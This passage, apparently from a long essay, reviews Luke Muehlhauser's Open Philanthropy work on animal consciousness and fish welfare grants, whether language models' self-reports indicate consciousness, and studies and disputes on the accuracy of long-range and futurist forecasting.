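The last column is generally higher because Muehlhauser suspected that, on reflection, he would care about a slightly broader range of processes than the human examples cover. He expected lay readers to be surprised that he rated chimpanzees so low and crabs so high. His uncertainty pulled both estimates toward the middle. Asked to defend these estimates, he said he could argue for about a 10% chance that chimpanzees are not conscious. Simple learning processes, shaped by evolution and by reward and punishment, might produce nearly all animal behavior, while consciousness might require a kind of reasoning about oneself that only humans have.

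The four factors explain how Muehlhauser arrived at his probabilities better than they justify them. He had no rule for combining the factors, and someone who accepted all four could reach quite different probabilities. He had tested himself on trivia questions and seemed well calibrated on them, but he had no similar evidence that his judgments about consciousness were well calibrated.

In *New Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, Muehlhauser (2017) called the probabilities "made-up" and said it wasn't clear what anyone should do based on them. He published them anyway because people already act on implicit probabilities when they treat fish differently from rocks, and because a number is easier to dispute than a vague impression.

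### Fish grants and moral weight

Muehlhauser wrote that his early findings led Open Philanthropy, which had been undecided about funding fish welfare, to look for grants in that area before the report came out. He had hoped to find a reason why the probability of consciousness would drop sharply somewhere between humans and simpler animals, but had given up. Without one, he could not justify a large gap in probability between chickens and fish. People also kill far more fish than chickens, and some ways of helping fish looked cheap.

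By late June 2017 Lewis Bollard, who ran the farm animal program, had recommended more than $1 million in fish welfare grants. Good Ventures' *Dyrevernalliansen* (2017) describes one of these grants, which gave $378,000 to a Norwegian animal protection group that planned to work with fish farmers and retailers. Open Philanthropy also gave the Albert Schweitzer Foundation €299,000 to develop a welfare standard for German retailers.

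More funding followed that year, including $285,000 in September for standards covering four to six farmed species, according to Good Ventures' *Global Animal Partnership* (2017). In November the Aquaculture Stewardship Council, which certifies fish farms, received $533,036, according to Good Ventures' *Aquaculture Stewardship Council* (2017). Open Philanthropy also allowed the Humane Slaughter Association to use a grant to fund research on crabs, lobsters, octopuses and squid as well as fish, although Muehlhauser had thought crabs unlikely to be conscious.

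Open Philanthropy's *Aquaculture Stewardship Council Fish Welfare Standard Development* explains that Bollard began looking into fish because fish farming affects so many animals. That fits with Muehlhauser's account. Open Philanthropy had reason to care about farming on that scale if fish matter morally, and Muehlhauser's findings removed one reason to assume they don't.

Whether fish grants are a good use of money also depends on moral weight, which the report left for later. Muehlhauser imagined a fixed sum that could greatly improve the lives of 10,000 trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 people. For the animals he was most interested in, he thought probabilities of moral patienthood below 1% or above 99% were hard to justify, while moral weights might differ by several orders of magnitude. The choice could therefore depend much more on the weights than on the probabilities. If a trout's welfare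 counted for a thousandth as much as a person's, helping 10,000 trout would do about as much good as helping ten people to the same degree, even if trout were certainly conscious.

Muehlhauser listed factors that might affect moral weight, such as how intense an animal's experiences are, how long they seem to last, and how unified its mind is. He returned to the subject in August 2018 with *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight*, adapted from internal notes. He described it as quickly written brainstorming that didn't state his endorsed views or Open Philanthropy's. In 2017 he had warned that moral weight could eventually undermine the case for grants to help fish but not the case for grants to help chickens, and the 2018 notes were too tentative to settle whether it would.

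### Objections

Some of the best criticism came from people who shared most of Muehlhauser's assumptions. Brian Tomasik, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, agreed with him about physicalism, functionalism and fuzzy boundaries, but concluded that everything is conscious to some degree. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), Tomasik treats consciousness as a concept that everything fits at least slightly, humans closely and electrons hardly at all. A single electron would never matter in practice, but the roughly 10^80 electrons in the universe might matter together.

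Muehlhauser replied that nobody uses other concepts this way. For example, someone who loves contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to feel a little affection for sea slugs, whatever measure of similarity one uses. Tomasik answered that even a tiny degree of fit matters to anyone trying to maximize something, because huge numbers can make up for it. They disagree about what to value, and Open Philanthropy noted that there may be no experiment that could settle this. Tomasik found it unappealing that suffering in fundamental physics might outweigh everything else, and he gave some weight to other views.

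The philosopher Keith Frankish, whose papers had strengthened Muehlhauser's confidence in illusionism, questioned whether consciousness was the right thing to ask about. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Keith Frankish, January 24, 2017* (2017), he suggests judging the moral status of fish by what they can do and what they prefer, rather than by asking whether they "feel pain". He thought a being must have preferences about its own internal states to have moral weight, and a chess computer that "wants" to win lacks these. Muehlhauser largely accepted Frankish's doubts about the concept of consciousness. He expected "consciousness" to break down into many separate capacities as science advanced, and said he organized the report around the word reluctantly, because nobody could yet name those capacities.

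A participant in the June question session also objected that Muehlhauser wrote as if there were a fact about whether fruit flies are conscious, even though he leaned toward thinking that where consciousness begins depends partly on how we choose to use the word. Muehlhauser answered that the same is true of "mountain", yet people can still sensibly discuss whether a city is likely to contain one. The participant replied that much more depends on how we use "consciousness", especially for insects and simple programs. The table supports this reply, since changing the definition barely affects the estimate for chimpanzees but nearly triples the one for crabs.

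Another participant asked why a funder should rely on one analyst's preferences. Muehlhauser made moral judgments by predicting what he would value if he knew more and had longer to think, an approach many philosophers reject. He replied that the colleagues most involved in such questions also found this approach plausible. He added that the staff choosing farm animal grants disagreed with some of his intuitions and did not rely on his alone. The participant suspected that those colleagues had influenced one another. Muehlhauser acknowledged that even if he spent a year writing a defense, it would probably not convince the participant, or thoroughly convince himself.

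### Machines that describe experiences

As a functionalist, Muehlhauser believed that the right program would be conscious on any hardware. He still gave AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a less than 5% chance of being conscious. It shares no ancestry with humans, its artificial neurons resemble real ones only in a very abstract way, and it could only play Go. He could also trace much of what it did and saw nothing that looked like consciousness. He kept the chance above zero because many scholars hold views that seem to imply AlphaGo was conscious.

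Some of these reasons don't apply to today's language models, which can do many things and whose inner workings even their developers only partly understand. They also describe experiences in detail, which only humans did in Muehlhauser's table of features. He thought that almost any behavior could occur without consciousness, but he said in a footnote that human-style verbal reports of conscious experience might be an exception for systems of reasonable size.

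Language models make that exception hard to defend as he stated it. They are trained on human writing, much of it about pain, pleasure and inner life, so a model might describe feelings convincingly just by continuing text as a person would. A narrower exception could still hold for reports that accurately track what is happening inside the system.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for something like this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey artificially activated a known concept inside Claude models and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence that Claude has some access to its internal states, though an unreliable one, but Lindsey did not conclude that Claude is conscious.

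In one experiment in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Cameron Berg and colleagues suppressed a model's internal features associated with deception and role-play, and the model claimed to have experiences more often. This counts against dismissing every such claim as role-play. But a model that is role-playing less might still reproduce the way people usually write about themselves.

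Muehlhauser's reasoning suggests that accurate introspection would not prove much by itself, because a system might monitor its internal states without being conscious. But he found theories that involve some kind of self-modeling the most promising, which would make accurate introspection better evidence of consciousness than fluent talk about feelings.

Muehlhauser had hoped to learn more by building programs. By 2017 he had begun a small experiment with a programmer and was considering looking for five researchers to fund on the same approach. Frankish doubted that the low-level details of such programs would change anyone's moral intuitions much. Muehlhauser worried that the larger project would compete with more urgent work for scarce talent. When asked at the June session whether the report had changed any grant recommendations, he named only the fish grants. No known document shows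 that the report shaped Open Philanthropy's work on AI.

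## Studies of long-range forecasting, 2017 to 2019, and the dispute since

Muehlhauser's work on AI timelines depended on whether anyone can usefully forecast events ten or more years ahead. *Futurism's Track Record*, a LessWrong post from about 2014, examined many old technology predictions and concluded fairly confidently that futurists were good at judging what would become technologically possible, as long as they respected known physics. In its view, they often expected these technologies too soon and had little idea which inventions would sell or how society would change.

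These were impressions, and part of the method favored futurists. Where nobody yet knew whether a technology was possible, as with human-level AI, the author counted growing agreement among intellectuals as a sign futurists were right. Muehlhauser was much less confident in his 2017 and 2019 studies.

### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

Muehlhauser (2017) examined *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener that is one of the most respected works of professional futurism. Kahn had been a nuclear strategist at RAND before he co-founded the Hudson Institute and turned to long-term forecasting. The book lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered "very likely" in the last third of the 20th century.

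Richard Albright had already scored the list in 2002, by a method Muehlhauser thought reasonable. Eight judges with experience in a range of scientific fields independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale:

1. "Bingo": a truly remarkable prediction that came true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

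Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Two of the four worst-rated were about human hibernation. The judges disagreed most about vague forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

The 45% result is hard to judge. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so there is nothing to compare it with. Albright's cutoff is also strict. A forecast that six judges rated "Okay" and two rated "Not Yet" would average 2.25 and fail.

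Kahn and Wiener's confidence is easier to criticize. They wrote that one could find "a responsible opinion" arguing that each innovation had a great likelihood of arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. They may have expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive, or they may only have considered 90 to 95 of them quite likely, with chances of perhaps 65 to 90% each.

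Muehlhauser preferred the first reading because of a second list in the book, with 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they thought everything on the main list was likelier than everything on this one, they gave each of the 100 forecasts a chance above 83%. But they may have meant only that the second list was less likely on the whole.

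A calculation can illustrate how overconfident they would have been. The Brier score takes the gap between a stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then squares the gap and averages the squares. Lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave every forecast a 92.5% chance and 45% came true, they would score:

0.45 × (1 − 0.925)² + 0.55 × (0.925)² ≈ 0.47

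Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. On the more lenient reading, which gives each forecast a 77.5% chance, Kahn and Wiener would score about 0.35, which is still worse. Muehlhauser also thought they were overconfident on either reading, and "hugely" so on the one he preferred.

### Seven obstacles

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for larger collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. His main finding was that it is hard to learn much from them, and he gave seven reasons.

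Many old forecasts are too vague to score. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be checked the same way, because it included no standard of reliability. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody kept the right records. Another 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, but the available sources covered other years, so the scorers had to do some guessing.

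Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time was overconfident if they claimed 90% confidence, but not if they claimed 50%. There is usually no baseline either, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a simple continuation of the trend, to show how hard the forecasts were. Two of the studies Muehlhauser found reported accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, but without a baseline, the higher figure might only mean that the forecasts were easier.

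The remaining three obstacles would make it hard to learn from even a well-scored collection of forecasts. Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, and those who ran the best-known studies never seem to have checked the results. When one method did better than another, Muehlhauser usually couldn't tell why, because nobody had assigned forecasters to methods at random. Finally, old forecasts about technology or population might be a poor guide to those grantmakers make.

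To get better evidence, Muehlhauser approached the researchers behind a large 2013 evaluation of technology forecasts, who had been unusually transparent about their methods, and paid for a follow-up on long-range forecasts. The resulting study, Mullins (2018), had a publicly registered plan, although Mullins changed some of the source documents. Muehlhauser learned little from it because much of the material was vague or hard to check, and he was not convinced by its model of how well random guesses would have done.

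These doubts also weaken part of his 2015 study of AI timelines, which claimed that projecting a trend usually beats asking experts. He based that claim on an earlier review by Mullins, which drew on the same research project as the 2013 evaluation. If nobody knows how hard each set of forecasts was, trend projections may have done better partly because their questions were easier.

### Tetlock's forecasts come due

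The psychologist Philip Tetlock had run two projects that avoided most of these problems. Forecasters gave probabilities on precise questions with a fixed set of answers, so he could calculate how well random guessing would do. Open Philanthropy had funded some of his later research.

Tetlock's Good Judgment Project mostly covered events one to six months away. Its superforecasters were about as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but the project could not test that. Some questions also became easier over time because they asked whether something would happen by a certain date, and as that date approached, forecasters already knew what had happened in most of the period.

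Tetlock's older project, Expert Political Judgment, included questions about events 10 and 25 years away, but most of the forecasts he called "long-term" in the results he published in 2005 covered three to five years. Muehlhauser pointed out that expert accuracy in the project fell *toward* chance, though people often cite it as proof that accuracy falls to chance after five years. He added that the drop was smaller than he had assumed when he first heard that claim.

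He was also unsure how far Tetlock's results applied to Open Philanthropy. Its staff knew about Tetlock's research, and many had practiced calibration. But they wrote their forecasts quickly while preparing grants, often in vague terms, and on subjects with no clear record of how often similar events happen.

By 2022 the 25-year forecasts had reached their end dates. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers, and forecasts from 1997 about which borders would change. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the analysis. Tetlock and his coauthors thank Muehlhauser in the acknowledgements for his "prodding and support" and say that without him the article "might never have been written". In March 2023, Muehlhauser added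 a reference to the results to his 2019 report.

The table gives average Brier scores, along with a measure of discrimination from *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same team. Discrimination is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

| Subject | Forecasters | Brier score | Discrimination at 5 years | Discrimination at 25 years |
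|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | Specialists | 0.034 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear proliferation | Others | 0.057 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes | Specialists | 0.097 | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |
| Border changes | Others | 0.092 | about 0.86 | about 0.75 |

These events were rare, so anyone could easily beat the Brier score of 0.25 for always saying 50% by giving low probabilities. A fairer benchmark is the score from giving every question the rate at which the events actually happened, which is about 0.08 for proliferation and 0.13 for borders. The nuclear specialists beat this benchmark by a wide margin. For example, they gave Pakistan a 71% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power over 25 years, compared with 51% from the others.

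This is probably the best evidence that some people can forecast some events 25 years ahead, but it comes from very few people. Thirteen took part in 1988, four of them nuclear specialists, and 34 in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero, partly because the scale had no option between 0 and 10%. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance, and conceded that they had asked easy questions in a calm period of history.

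In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. A good record on ordinary events therefore does not show that a forecaster can judge the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

### Are futurists "fine"?

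In 2022 Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had been arguing that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common reply was that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, answered with new data on the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for entertaining fiction rather than accurate predictions.

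Arb Research, a small consultancy, spent about eight weeks collecting predictions from roughly a third of the writers' nonfiction and scoring them. It also rated how far each one departed from conventional wisdom at the time. These are the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Correct, leaving out ambiguous and near misses | Correct among difficult predictions, on the same basis |
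|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. He thought Clarke's forecasts were solid and Heinlein's were bad. Recent forecasts of transformative AI involved far more work than these writers' casual remarks, so he expected them to be more reliable. He thought the possibility of transformative AI should be taken seriously even if the recent forecasts were only as good as Asimov's, or as poor as Heinlein's.

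He also read the results for *The Year 2000* differently from Muehlhauser. He agreed that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, but thought that getting 40 to 50% of interesting predictions right still showed some foresight. The distinction is useful to a funder, because a forecast with a 45% chance of being right may be well worth acting on, as long as the funder doesn't treat it as 95% likely.

Arb's scores depend heavily on judgment. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb marked this as correct. When a reader objected in the online discussion of Karnofsky's post, Arb's data collector agreed to change the score and accepted that most entries were much less precise than the questions modern forecasters use. Another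 reader suspected that writers whose predictions aged badly might never have become famous enough to be included.

Dan Luu, a former Google engineer, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a long essay published by September 2022. Luu took the names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as literally written. Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Most of the others made predictions too vague or too distant to score.

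Luu thought these futurists had applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely understood, and had not learned from their mistakes. Luu contrasted them with some better forecasters chosen from memory, and admitted that choosing them this way could bias the comparison. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his predictions right. Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s gave no clear dates, but foresaw how important the web browser would become. Luu attributed their success to deep knowledge of their field.

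Luu also accused Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding results up. Karnofsky had called Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", citing a project in which volunteers rated 105 predictions about 2019. By Luu's count, only three had average ratings that rounded to "true". Luu objected to leaving near misses out of Arb's totals, and to counting a series of questions about computers in sport as a correct prediction.

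The treatment of near misses explains only part of the gap. Even if every ambiguous result and near miss in Arb's data is counted as wrong, Asimov scores 35%, Clarke 40% and Heinlein 28%, several times the scores Luu gave the futurists. The rest of the gap must come from which predictions each side counted, how literally they read them, and which people they chose. Neither side had a baseline, so their percentages cannot show whether futurists are good or bad at forecasting. Muehlhauser had reached much the same conclusion in 2019.

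Readers of the 2019 report had raised a more basic objection that also applies here. They said that asking whether long-range forecasting is feasible is too general. Ten-year forecasts range from ones anyone can make, such as that the Sun will still exist, to ones nobody can make, such as the result of a coin flip, so an average accuracy rate mostly reflects which questions someone chose to ask.

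According to Tetlock and colleagues, the political scientist Daniel Treisman responded to Tetlock's results by suggesting that expertise should help most where events have regular causes that are not obvious to everyone. Building a nuclear weapon takes known technical steps, while borders change for many different local reasons. His suggestion fits Luu's view that deep knowledge matters, but the specialists on borders also had deep knowledge, and it gave them no advantage.

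### The funder's own forecasts

Open Philanthropy had meanwhile begun experimenting with recording its own numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. By October, Muehlhauser was the main person responsible for improving its forecasting, as he explained in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016). Open Philanthropy also paid developers to build a calibration training program for its staff and the public. Staff attached predictions to grants, such as a 70% chance that a group would have employees in two more European countries by a certain date.

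Javier Prieto reported in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022) that the staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and scored 743 of them as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, only modestly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always predicting 50%. Calibration was reasonably good overall. Only eight predictions were made with more than 90% confidence, and just slightly more than half of them came true.

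The staff were weaker at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not. Muehlhauser explained this by saying that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but this skill takes research, and most staff forecasts took seconds or minutes. The staff also usually scored their own predictions, which may have made the results look better.

Longer-range predictions were about as accurate as shorter ones, perhaps because staff avoided distant questions that looked too hard. Only 13% of the predictions had horizons of four years or more. A ten-year forecast made at the start of the program would not have come due until 2026, so Open Philanthropy could not yet learn about long-range forecasting from the record, as Muehlhauser hoped it eventually would.

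In 2019 Open Philanthropy also commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Overall they did slightly better than chance, and worse than Metaculus usually does on similar types of question, despite cash prizes. In 2024 Open Philanthropy made forecasting a separate grantmaking area with two full-time staff, as Benjamin Tereick (2024) announced in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*.

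For AI timelines, the funder turned to detailed quantitative models. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and when someone could afford it. Karnofsky summarized the result as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The model partly returned to the brain-based projections that Muehlhauser and his colleagues had given "very little weight" in 2016, though it also allowed for better algorithms and higher spending. Tom Davidson studied whether advanced AI could cause explosive economic growth.

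Luu argued that such models can make a guess look rigorous. In Cotra's model, the chance of transformative AI ranges from 34% if computing gets no cheaper after 2025 to 88% if computing power is free and unlimited. Luu thought the crucial estimate of how much cheaper computing would get had little support. The criticism is a good reason to doubt the precise percentages, but critics can at least see from the model which number to dispute. In 2015, Muehlhauser had found that almost no AI forecasts made this possible.
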